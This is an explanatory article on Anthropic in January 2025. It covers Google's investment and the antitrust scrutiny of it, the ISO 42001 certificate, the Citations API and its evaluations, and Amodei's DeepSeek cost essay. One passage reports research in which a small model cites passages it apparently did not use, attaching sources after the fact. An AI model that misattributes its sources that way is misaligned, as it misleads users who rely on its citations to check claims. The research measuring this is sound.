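# Anthropic in January 2025: the ISO 42001 certificate, Citations, Google's investment and the DeepSeek essay

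## What was Anthropic in January 2025, and what did Google's reported investment add?

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, including the siblings Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei. According to The New York Times' *Inside Google’s Investment in Anthropic* (2025), the siblings left OpenAI after disagreements over how it funded its technology and released it through Microsoft.

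Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

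In January 2025 Anthropic's most capable model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the previous June. Sales were growing fast from a small base. The Financial Times heard that they had reached an annual rate of $1 billion in December, while Meenaktshi, writing for Reuters, put the rate at about $875 million. Investors did not expect a profit soon, because developing a leading model costs so much, and Anthropic depended on outside funding, including $8 billion from Amazon. It was also short of chips. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly invests $1B+ in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that month that Anthropic limited customers' use of its models partly because its systems were struggling to keep up with demand.

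### Training, chips and export controls

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its parameters. Training is the process that sets them. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model guesses the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters a little so that the right fragment becomes likelier. This happens over and over, across trillions of words. Reasoning training comes later. The model gets problems whose answers a computer can check, writes out its steps, and receives a reward when it ends up with the correct answer. (The general name for learning from rewards is reinforcement learning.)

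All of this is arithmetic, and "computing power", or "compute", is how much of it a company can do. Models trained with more compute have tended to be better. A finished model also uses compute each time it answers a customer, so a company with a popular model needs chips long after training ends.

AI chips do many multiplications at once, and developers link thousands of them together for a single training run. Most come from Nvidia, whose H100 was the main chip American AI companies used at the start of 2025. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. Young AI companies mostly rent chips from cloud providers, which own the data centres. The largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

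Export controls are US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department introduced the main rules for AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for Chinese customers. In October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover the H800, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20, which it could still sell to China in January 2025.

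### The month in order

- **6 January:** The Wall Street Journal published an op-ed on chip export controls by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term.
- **13 January:** Anthropic announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages AI.
- **20 January:** The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download.
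- **22 January:** The Financial Times reported Google's new investment in Anthropic.
- **23 January:** Anthropic released Citations, a feature that ties Claude's answers to passages in source documents.
- **27 January:** Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day as investors took in DeepSeek's results.
- **29 January:** Amodei published the essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls".

### What the Financial Times reported, and what court filings added

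The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people with knowledge of the deal, reported that Google was investing more than $1 billion in Anthropic, on top of about $2 billion it had already committed. The Irish Times carried the story as *Google invests further $1bn in OpenAI rival Anthropic*. In a separate deal, Anthropic was close to raising $2 billion from venture capital investors, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, at a valuation of about $60 billion. Google and Anthropic declined to comment, so Google's investment was unconfirmed that day, and the story gave no terms.

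The terms of Google's investment became public in March. Anthropic had submitted papers in the US government's antitrust case against Google, and Anthropic's law firm sent an unredacted copy to The New York Times, which had argued for more public access to the case. Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. It had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. It had invested more than $3 billion and, under a 2023 agreement, was due to invest another $750 million in September 2025 as convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares.

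The New York Times put Google's investment in 2023 at more than $2 billion, which leaves roughly $1 billion for later, consistent with the January story. The newspaper did not say when the later money arrived, so a document supports the amount, but the timing still rests on the four unnamed people. In the other deal, which was larger than expected, Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics.

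At a valuation of $60 billion, Google's $1 billion investment in January would buy less than 2% of Anthropic, so it did more to protect Google's existing stake than to enlarge it. Google had bought most of that stake when Anthropic was far cheaper. Its first investment was $300 million for roughly 10%, as Mollman (2023) described in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*. By March 2025, Google's 14% stake was worth about $8.6 billion on paper, well over twice what it had paid.

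### Why a competitor would pay

Google sells its own Gemini models to many of the same customers as Anthropic. One reason for Google to fund a rival is that Anthropic is also its customer, so some of the money comes back. Anthropic buys large amounts of computing power from Google and Amazon, and had agreed to use chips and cloud services from some of its investors.

Google's other reason for investing was insurance. It had invented the technology underneath models like Claude but lagged in selling it. If Claude beat Gemini, Google would still profit as a shareholder in Anthropic. Chris Nicholson, a venture investor, told The New York Times that Google had enough cash to "bet on multiple horses". Google's own explanation was that it invests in companies to make a return and to grow the market.

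Google's investment appealed to Anthropic because it offered a second supplier. Amazon was the bigger partner in January 2025. It had committed more money, Anthropic was to train future models on its Trainium chips, and the two companies were planning Project Rainier, a cluster with more than five times the computing capacity Anthropic had used for its best models at the time. Relying that heavily on one cloud provider leaves a company little room to bargain. Anthropic told the court that it had worked to avoid ownership or domination by any single technology giant, and taking money from two competing ones is an obvious way to do that. As SiliconANGLE pointed out, it was unclear at the time whether Google's new money would also mean more use of Google's chips, though that has since become very clear.

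### What the competition authorities made of it

Two months before the report of new money, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under merger law. It had opened a formal inquiry on 24 October 2024 and ruled on 19 November, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). To qualify, Google would have needed at least "material influence" over Anthropic, and the CMA found no evidence that Google had the ability to exercise any. The deal also had to be large enough. The CMA found that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and left open whether the two companies' combined market share would have been enough, according to Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation*. Because the CMA ruled only on jurisdiction, it did not decide whether the partnership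 harmed competition.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under its chair Lina Khan, had studied Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI. Its staff published their findings on 17 January 2025, five days before news of Google's new investment. They warned that such deals could make it expensive for an AI developer to switch cloud providers and could give the provider sensitive information about the developer. The findings were not legally binding, and Khan was about to leave.

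The serious threat to Google's stake came from the Justice Department. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had broken antitrust law to protect its search engine. MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* reported that in November the department proposed, among other remedies, that Google give up its interests in AI products that might compete with search. So when Google reportedly increased its stake in Anthropic in January 2025, the government was already asking a court to make it sell that stake.

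Anthropic fought the proposal. Its lawyers argued that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to raise capital, and Tom Brown, one of its founders, wrote that the company would "suffer grievous harm". MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle* reports that the department tried to keep Brown's written testimony out of the case but did not object to a brief from the company. Then, on 7 March 2025, the department dropped the forced sale and asked only that Google notify the government before investing in AI. Mehta entered final judgment on 5 December 2025. Both sides appealed, and Google still has its stake. The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) shows that the appeal court had not yet scheduled argument in late October 2026.

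### What followed

Google's investment of January 2025 now looks small compared with what followed. By the time Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Google had invested about $23 billion, and it bought roughly another $10 billion of shares alongside the listing, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. About $10 billion of the $23 billion came under a March 2026 agreement, which also lets Anthropic ask for more if it meets certain conditions, including revenue targets that it redacted from the public version. The size of that further amount is uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, read the filing as allowing up to $20 billion, while Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, gave $30 billion, based on the contracts attached to the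 filing.

Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, slightly less than in early 2025, and its stake is worth about $147 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Other investors were also buying, the price kept rising, and Google's stake is still capped, now at 14.99%. Google's convertible notes have become shares, and Amazon holds every note still outstanding, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) worked out in *Adding it Up*.

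Google still has no vote because its shares are of a non-voting class, which Anthropic created mainly for what it calls strategic business partners. These shares generally turn into voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the directors.

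The larger change is that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is more than three and a half times everything Google has invested. The $1 billion investment reported in January 2025 would cover about three weeks of that spending, on average. Anthropic has also agreed to buy further TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery from 2028 to 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion.

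Critics call such deals circular because the supplier finances its own sales. That description fitted fairly well in early 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was small and its investors' money paid for much of its computing. It fits less well now, because revenue from customers can cover the Google minimum. That minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year, and Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by the figures in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Revenue would have to grow further to cover all of Anthropic's computing commitments, which Rijo puts at $895.4 billion.

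Like Amazon and Microsoft, Google also resells Claude to many customers through its cloud marketplace, for a fee. Sales through the three companies' marketplaces rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, and were about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic warned its new shareholders that these companies may put their own need for chips first, and may learn things about Anthropic's operations that help them compete with it. Khan, who has left the FTC, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

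The CMA's test of influence would be harder to apply today. Google has no more say in Anthropic's board decisions than it had in 2024, but it is now a supplier that Anthropic cannot easily leave. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

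## What did the ISO certificate and the Citations feature let outsiders check?

In January 2025, Anthropic offered both its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and its Citations feature as grounds for trust. The certificate, dated 13 January, concerns how the company runs its AI work, and Citations, released on 23 January, concerns individual answers from Claude. Outsiders can verify less with them than the announcements suggest. The certificate is evidence that an auditor found working procedures, and a citation proves that the quoted passage is in the document.

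### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI work. Its binding requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The organisation defines what the system covers and whom its AI affects (clause 4), and its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (5). It plans how to find and treat risks (6), provides trained staff and keeps documents (7), and carries out the plans (8). It checks the results through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews (9) and corrects what went wrong (10).

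Most of that would be familiar to anyone who has worked with ISO 27001, the older standard for information security. The impact assessment is more specific to AI. The company has to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. In an ordinary risk assessment, it could consider only how a harmful answer would affect the business, but here it also has to consider the person who received the answer.

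An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is a specific measure, such as recording where training data came from or keeping logs of what a system does. A company need not adopt all 38. It chooses controls based on its own risk assessment, checks the annex for any it has missed, and writes a Statement of Applicability listing the controls it applies and those it excludes, with reasons.

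The audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the documents and decides whether the company is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents say. If the rules call for an impact assessment before each launch, for example, the auditor can pick a launch and ask to see the assessment. The company must deal with serious failures before it gets a certificate. Certificates normally last three years, and the auditor returns at least once a year.

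### Who audited Anthropic

Anthropic got its certificate from Schellman, a private American audit firm (Anthropic, 2025). The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a national accreditation body, has approved Schellman to issue certificates against the standard, ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB opened its accreditation programme for the standard in January 2024, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Schellman (2024) announced on 24 September that it was the first firm to win this accreditation, less than four months before Anthropic announced its certificate.

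Anthropic's certificate came before the standard for AI auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, which was published on 7 July 2025 (IEC, 2025). Until then, certifiers had ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing any management system. ISO (2025) says it added the new standard because auditors need specialised knowledge to judge matters such as data quality and transparency. In January 2025, customers therefore had no published international standard for what an AI auditor should know, though this doesn't mean that Schellman did a poor job.

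A company also chooses which products and teams its management system covers, and the certificate states that scope. Anthropic put the certificate on its Trust Center but named no products in the announcement. The best public hint is an Anthropic help page that lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, with a separate article for consumer versions of Claude. This doesn't prove that the consumer versions fall outside the scope or show whether the scope includes the teams that train the models, so a buyer who needs to know would have to read the certificate.

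The certificate appears to be current. Anthropic still cited it as independent validation in July 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has included it since 21 October 2025 but gives no scope or expiry date. On the usual three-year cycle, it would expire around January 2028.

### What the certificate is worth

The certificate does not show whether a particular Claude model is safe. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic has a process for testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, that somebody is responsible for it, and that staff recorded the results. The auditor does not rerun the test or decide how much risk is acceptable. The standard leaves each company to set its own risk criteria, so two companies that accept very different levels of risk can hold the same certificate.

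Anthropic described the ISO 42001 certificate as "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for handling risks, which is about right except for the word "comprehensive". Anthropic made a broader claim in its headline, where it called the certification "for responsible AI".

The argument for the certificate is that customers need this routine kind of evidence too. A bank that wants to use Claude cannot go through Anthropic's internal records, and without an outside auditor it has only Anthropic's word that anyone follows the policies. Anaplan, which sells business-planning software, compares the standard to ISO 27001, which also covers an organisation's management system rather than a piece of software. The certificate is useful to a purchasing department, but it offers little to someone worried about what the next model will be able to do.

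The certificate does not set Anthropic far apart, either. Anaplan names Amazon's cloud business AWS, Microsoft, Snowflake and ServiceNow among the other holders.

The certificate also does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act. ANSI describes the standard as aligned with the Act, but the certificate covers an organisation, while the Act sets duties for particular AI systems and models. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the harmonised standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies that follow those standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act's requirements.

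An ISO auditor checks whether Anthropic has a procedure for finding out what its models do, whereas outside testers can examine the models themselves. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the non-profit METR among the independent organisations that have tested its models.

### How Citations produces a quotation

Citations is a tool for developers who build products on Claude through its API, the interface by which their software sends requests to the model. They might be making an assistant that answers questions about contracts or financial statements. Developers could already tell Claude to quote its sources, but a model that types out a quotation can get the words wrong or make the passage up. Anthropic gave the copying to ordinary software instead:

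1. The developer sends Claude one or more documents with a question and turns citations on.
2. Software splits the documents into sentences, after extracting the text if the document is a PDF. Developers can also supply their own chunks, which suits lists and transcripts.
3. Claude writes an answer. Beside the claims it takes from the documents, it outputs references to the chunks in a fixed format.
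4. Software reads the references, copies out the matching text and returns it with its location. The location is a range of characters in plain text, a page range in a PDF, or a range of blocks if the developer supplied the chunks.

*Citations*, Anthropic's developer documentation, gives an example in which a user asks what colour the grass and sky are, and the source document has two sentences: "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Character positions start at 0, and the end position is the first character left out. The first sentence has 19 characters and a space after it, so it runs from 0 to 20, and the second has 16 characters, so it runs from 20 to 36. Claude's answer comes back in pieces. "The grass is green" cites characters 0 to 20 and "the sky is blue" cites characters 20 to 36, while linking words such as "According to the document" have no citation.

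Claude cannot invent the quotation, because software copies it from the document. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* describes the pointers as "guaranteed" to be valid. But the claim beside the quotation is still ordinary model output and can be wrong. If Claude wrote that the grass is blue and pointed to characters 0 to 20, the software would return "The grass is green." next to it, and anyone would see the mistake. A mistake could be much harder to see in a long contract, where Claude might report a deadline and cite the clause that sets it but miss an exception three pages later. The feature also doesn't protect against errors in the document itself.

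The day after Citations was released, the software developer Willison (2025) tested it on his own review of AI in 2024 and described the result in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*. Asked for the top trends, Claude answered that 18 organisations had models ranking above the original GPT-4, with 70 such models in total. The citation pointed to characters 288 to 531 of the review, which contain both numbers. Willison noted that developers still have to search for the relevant documents and give them to Claude to answer from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Claude cannot cite a document that the search misses.

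### Does the cited passage support the claim?

Citation correctness is whether the cited passage supports the claim attached to it. The launch figures bear on this only loosely. Anthropic (2025) said that Citations increased "recall accuracy by up to 15%" compared with most systems that developers had built for themselves. Anthropic measured this in its own internal evaluations, and "up to" makes it a best case. (The copy of the post on claude.com carries a June 2025 date, but the launch was on 23 January.)

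The other figure comes from a customer, Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms. Its chief executive, Tarun Amasa, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. The figure combines invented sources and broken formatting, and the design of Citations should prevent most of both. A rate of 0% does not mean that every claim matched its source.

Within weeks, *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a better test. The researchers, from MIT and Meta, were developing a rival method. They ran Citations itself, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on LongBench-Cite, a set of questions about long documents. They used another AI model, GPT-4o, to judge recall (how fully the cited text supports each statement) and precision (whether each cited passage supports the statement at all).

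| Test set | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Chat (varied questions) | 61.2 | 81.7 |
| MultiFieldQA (one document) | 76.8 | 98.4 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 61.9 | 94.1 |
| DuReader (several documents, in Chinese) | 88.5 | 99.7 |
| GovReport (summaries of government reports) | 79.4 | 99.2 |

On four of the five sets, nearly everything Claude cited was relevant. However, the cited text quite often supported only part of a statement, or none of it. Claude's combined score was 81.3 out of 100, the highest in the comparison. SelfCite reached 79.1 with a much smaller model. Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model prompted to cite, had scored 67.2, but some of the gap between the two Claude scores must come from the better model and not from the feature.

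The test also showed that Citations did not split Chinese text properly. An average citation on the Chinese examples ran to about 800 tokens (word fragments), far too long to check quickly. Chuang and colleagues split the text themselves before the run they reported, so a developer relying on the default splitting would have got worse results in Chinese.

Two studies from 2026 tested how AI models cite in general, but neither tested Anthropic's Citations feature. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions, then had an AI judge compare their claims with the pages cited. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on facts. Its links worked in 98.7% of cases and 95.7% of its citations were on topic, but the sources supported only 76.8% of the claims. The scoring was strict because a citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited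 sentences before it, and the judge failed any claim it was uncertain about.

More searching made the models' citations less reliable. The share of supported claims fell from 80% with two tool calls to 57.9% with 150 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 78.6% to 16.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Open web research is harder than answering from a few supplied documents, and Citations doesn't depend on links that can break. But in both settings, a model can cite a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim.

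### Did Claude use the passage it cites?

In the launch post, Anthropic said that Claude can point to the "exact sentences and passages it uses to generate responses". The word "uses" makes this a claim about citation faithfulness, which is whether the model used the cited passage to produce its answer rather than attaching it afterwards. The mechanism does not establish this, because a model may produce an answer from its training and then cite a passage that fits, and that citation can still be correct.

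Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked for this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one per sentence. The researchers then added four words from one of its sentences to a passage that sentence had not cited, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

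On one set of questions based on Wikipedia, 52 of 371 citations (14%) moved to the altered passage. None moved without the planted words, because removing them restores the original prompt and so the original answer. The rate was 2.9% on a set that used other web pages, so it depends heavily on the material. Other teams had built three search agents from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and these were no more faithful.

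Another reading is that once the words are in the passage, a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check cases by hand to see which reading fits. Claude is also a far larger model, and its rate could be quite different.

Chuang and colleagues use a more direct measure. They delete the cited sentences and measure how far the model's probability of writing the same statement drops, then keep only the cited sentences and check whether the probability stays about the same. A Claude customer can do a crude version of this by removing a cited sentence and asking again. If Claude still makes the claim, it either found support elsewhere in the documents or did not need the documents.

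### The feature's present limits

At launch, Citations worked only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic now supports it on all active models, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but not in its Managed Agents service. Claude can still cite only text, so it cannot cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text. Developers must turn citations on for every document in a request or for none. They can attach a title and background notes to a document, but Claude can only read these, not cite them, so readers cannot check a claim based on the notes against a cited passage.

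Citations is also hard to use with software that needs answers in a rigid format. The earlier documentation warned that combining it with Structured Outputs, which forces answers into a set structure, would return an error. The current version suggests asking for one line per field, and warns that a prompt demanding only JSON, a common data format, may produce few citations or none. Even with the suggested prompt, the API does not guarantee a citation for every value, so developers have to check for missing ones.

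## Was Amodei right that DeepSeek's low training cost was on trend?

Amodei was roughly right, though he claimed more than he could prove with his numbers. In late January 2025, a popular story was that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted the $6 million figure but rejected the comparison. He argued that training costs had been falling quickly for years, so a model this cheap was to be expected around then. Whether DeepSeek's V3 was on trend depends on what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train, which he gave only as "a few $10M's".

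### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released V3 in December 2024. V3 is a general-purpose language model, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 followed on 20 January 2025 and added reasoning training to V3's pretrained base.

The well-known cost figure of $5.576 million is for V3. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it from 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. At $3 an hour, it would be $8.4 million. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those chip-hours, or less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek stated that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

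Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, on any one token. Much of the network is split into small sub-networks called experts. For each token, the model scores how well the experts suit it and uses the best eight, plus shared experts that process every token. A few experts can end up with most of the tokens while the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a small adjustment to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused.

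Another method shrinks the key-value cache. As a model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and on long texts they take up a lot of memory. V3 stores a much smaller compressed version instead. This helps mostly when running the model, so it explains V3's low prices better than its low training cost.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit ones. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can cause the others in its group to be rounded towards zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, added up the results at higher precision, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training gave.

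Amodei pointed out that outsiders can verify V3's size but not how many tokens DeepSeek trained it on. The stated hours are at least plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which for V3 comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2.664 million chip-hours, each H800 would have to do about 340 trillion operations a second, only about a sixth of its theoretical maximum for 8-bit numbers.

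### How R1 learned to reason

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with an experimental model, R1-Zero. They applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base, without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and software gave each one a reward *r* for a correct result in the right format. Training then strengthened or weakened each answer according to its "advantage":

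*A* = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, leaving aside the format reward. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the four correct ones. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

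R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 with written examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

### Why cheaper training can mean more spending

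Amodei explained this with three "dynamics". The first is scaling, in which models improve fairly smoothly as companies spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%.

The second is that the curve keeps shifting. He used the term "compute multiplier" for an improvement that cuts the computing needed for a given result. A 2x multiplier cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. He wrote that leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x.

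Amodei thinks companies will spend the savings on training smarter models, because a smarter model is worth so much more. Take a company with $100 million to spend on his illustrative curve. After a 2x multiplier, it can train a model that solves 60% of tasks for $50 million, or spend the full $100 million on one that solves about 66% and would have cost $200 million before. If those six points bring in more than $50 million, it keeps spending, and it may well raise the budget. This depends on customers paying for the extra ability, which a scaling curve can't guarantee. So far the spending has gone the way he expected, as Anthropic's own computing commitments show, though Anthropic also needs that capacity to serve customers.

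The third dynamic is a new kind of training with its own scaling curve. In January 2025 this was reasoning training, and companies were still near the bottom of the curve, where raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million produced "huge gains". That made it a good time for a newcomer with a strong pretrained model.

### Working the arithmetic

Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 4x a year. He also judged V3 to be about 2x worse than the leading American models, meaning that a model could match V3 at half their cost. Together, these estimates imply that a model like V3 should cost an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier.

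Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million. V3 beat the trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost more than that, and was otherwise on trend or behind it. "A few $10M's" would normally mean $20 million to $40 million, so on these assumptions Amodei was right.

The table gives the most that Sonnet could have cost for V3 to be merely on trend. That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, though, and drops to about $33 million if costs fall by a factor of three each year. Assuming a full year's gap between the models is also generous, because Amodei put the American models only seven to ten months ahead of V3.

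| Yearly fall in cost | Over a full year | Over 7 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4x (Amodei's guess) | $45 million | $25–35 million |
| 3x | $33 million | $21–28 million |
| 1.68x (his team's 2020 estimate) | $19 million | $15–17 million |

The 1.68x estimate covers only better algorithms, not cheaper hardware or more efficient use of it. Amodei also thought progress had sped up since, so the bottom row is probably too harsh. A later estimate is closer to the middle row. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), written largely at the research group Epoch AI, found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is 2.8x a year, but the paper's range of five to 14 months gives 1.8x to 5.3x, which over a full year would put the threshold between $20 million and $59 million.

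The factor of 2 for quality is just as uncertain. In Guo and colleagues' own comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat V3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (50.8% to 42.0%), which fits what Amodei wrote about coding, but V3 was far ahead on AIME (39.2% to 16.0%). The research firm SemiAnalysis scored V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o at 95.5 on an average of four benchmarks, nearly a tie. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, every threshold in the table halves, and V3 probably beat the trend.

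However, some of V3's strength in mathematics came from another model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used an early R1-series model to teach V3 to reason. Amodei's description of V3 as a "pure pretrained model" leaves this out. The $5.576 million does not appear to include the cost of making the R1-series model.

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, or 2.7 times after the allowance for quality. A 2.7x fall in seven to ten months equals 3.3x to 5.5x a year, a range that includes Amodei's guess of 4x. V3 looks like a good result on a steep trend rather than a break in the economics of AI, and he was right about that. His stronger verdict, that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that", holds only if Sonnet cost less or V3 was worse than he demonstrated.

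### One training run and a whole company

The $6 million story also compared the cost of one DeepSeek model's final training with the billions spent by whole American companies. Amodei cited a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. That is roughly 180 times V3's stated training cost. Training V3 used 4% of those chips, and the rest could run experiments, train other models and serve users.

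A purchase price isn't directly comparable with two months' rent either. His figures imply a price of $20,000 a chip, so buying just the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost $41 million.

Amodei guessed that the big American AI companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs. This argument is weaker than his point about training runs because he could not confirm the chip count. He had earlier told interviewers that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which was slightly wrong, since the report described a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s.

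### Objections to the essay

Amodei called R1 "much less interesting" than V3 as engineering and wrote that it essentially replicated o1. This undersells R1, and he never mentions R1-Zero. OpenAI had shown that reasoning training worked, but DeepSeek published a method, and R1-Zero showed that the method could work without human examples. Other companies could copy it, and Amodei's account leaves out this reason for the rush of reasoning models. The omission barely weakens his argument about cost, which is about V3. Guo and colleagues also credit the base model with much of the potential that reinforcement learning brought out, which supports his view that V3 was the bigger achievement.

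A more serious problem is that Amodei withheld the figure for one end of the trend, which readers need to check his claim. Other public figures from the time can't replace it. According to CTV News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That would make V3 more than 18 times cheaper, compared with the 16-fold drop expected if costs fell 4x a year for two years, but "much more" is too vague to test the trend.

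Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and was seeking money from investors that month, so it was convenient for him to argue that a cheap Chinese rival changed nothing fundamental. But he did concede that V3 contained "genuine and impressive innovations", and he made predictions that others could test.

### What R1 turned out to cost

One of these was that making R1, given V3, was "probably very cheap". DeepSeek published the cost in September 2025 with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported it as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

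Guo and colleagues break the $294,000 total down into $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training data and $82,000 for R1 itself, again at $2 per chip-hour. They used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 on R1. As with V3, the total covers the training runs but not the research. It leaves out the other chips DeepSeek used when it first tried the method on a smaller model. Even so, reasoning training added only about 5% to V3's stated cost. Amodei was right, and the result fits his claim that small sums could bring large gains at that stage.

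### Did the window close?

Amodei's other prediction has been less accurate. He wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models at the time, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more. Nearly two years later, several companies, including some Chinese ones, still can.

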